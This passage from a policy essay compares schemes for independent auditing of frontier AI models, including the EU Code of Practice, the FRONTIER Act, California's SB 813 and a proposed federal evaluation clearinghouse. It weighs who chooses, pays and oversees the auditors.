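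The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, developers could use the second exception fairly often.

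After release, developers must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model. This saves evaluators the cost of tokens, but the code does not specify who pays their staff.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer does not choose or hire these experts. The Commission would use this power to investigate particular concerns, so the power does not replace routine checks before release.

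The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press said the companies had agreed to "self-police". A company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty, so it gives the hospital little more than the companies' earlier pledges did.

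### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

In all these arrangements, the developer normally chooses who checks it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose giving that choice to a federal clearinghouse. It would accredit AI auditors, assign them to developers that opt in, and support them with fees collected from those developers. Garcia and Siegel Singh complain that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. This is a slight overstatement, since government institutes also test models, but it describes most of the market.

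The proposal shares central payment and outside assignment with the Gujarat experiment, but it would need re-checks as well.

The fee is voluntary, and a developer that joins can no longer choose its auditor, so developers need a good reason to join. Buyers might trust an audit more if the developer had not chosen the auditor. If enough buyers looked for this, they would see staying out as a bad sign. The developer with the safest models would join first, then the next safest would join to avoid being mistaken for one of the worst, and so on until only the worst remained outside. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on buyers knowing who has joined and caring enough to switch developers, and a hospital may not know which developer's model is inside a tool it uses.

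Costs could push developers the other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accreditation and assignment cost $20 million a year however many developers join, and that auditing each developer costs another $6 million. With five members, each pays $10 million. If two leave, the remaining three pay about $12.7 million each, which gives them more reason to leave too.

Congress could make membership more attractive by accepting the clearinghouse's audits in place of the ones the federal bill would require, or by telling federal agencies to buy AI only from members. Protection from lawsuits would probably attract developers too, but it would make it harder for customers to recover their losses when an audit was wrong.

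The clearinghouse's governance is a harder problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Their examples include *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. They conclude that Congress should ensure agencies can still oversee private auditors, even if the agencies can no longer do neutral technical work themselves.

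But a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to the same political pressure, and it would control accreditation, money and assignments. A White House that disliked an evaluator could use the clearinghouse to cut off its work at every member company, whereas a developer today can shut an evaluator out of only one. Giving the clearinghouse's head a fixed term might not help much if the president could dismiss that person anyway. Assigning evaluators by public random draw within each specialty would leave officials less room to punish or reward anyone. Congress could also make the clearinghouse a nonprofit outside the government, as it did with the overseer of company auditors, although a government regulator would probably still control its budget.

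The hospital would be better off with such a clearinghouse. Developers would pay the fee and pass on only a small amount in their prices. The hospital would know that nobody with an interest in the sale had picked the auditor, and it could look up the auditor's accreditation in one place. It would still have to compare its own notes with recordings, and it would gain much less if the audit reports stayed confidential.

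Congress could get much of this by changing two clauses of the federal bill. The under secretary, not the developer, would choose the IVO from the licensed list, and the registration fee would also pay for the IVO's work. The fee would be compulsory, so no developer could leave after a bad report. Developers can easily afford it. By definition, every very large developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so an IVO that cost $10 million a year would add at most 0.3 per cent to that spending. Developers might object more strongly to the government choosing who reads their confidential material. The risk of political interference would be the same as with the clearinghouse.

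| Scheme | Who admits the verifier | Who assigns it | Who pays | Who sees the report | Legal benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Nobody; the developer judges its competence | Developer | Developer; pay cannot depend on the result | Public, with redactions | None; the audit is a duty | Bill under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Department of Commerce | Developer | Developer; regulations would set any limits | Government in full; public with redactions | Immunity for the IVO, none for the developer | Bill under revision |
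| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The company that wants the audit | The same company, at market rates | The customer, which need not publish it | The audit is relevant evidence in court | Law from January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer applies the code's criteria | Developer | Not settled; free access to models after release | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act | In use; signing is voluntary |
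| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | For Congress to decide | For Congress to decide | Proposal |
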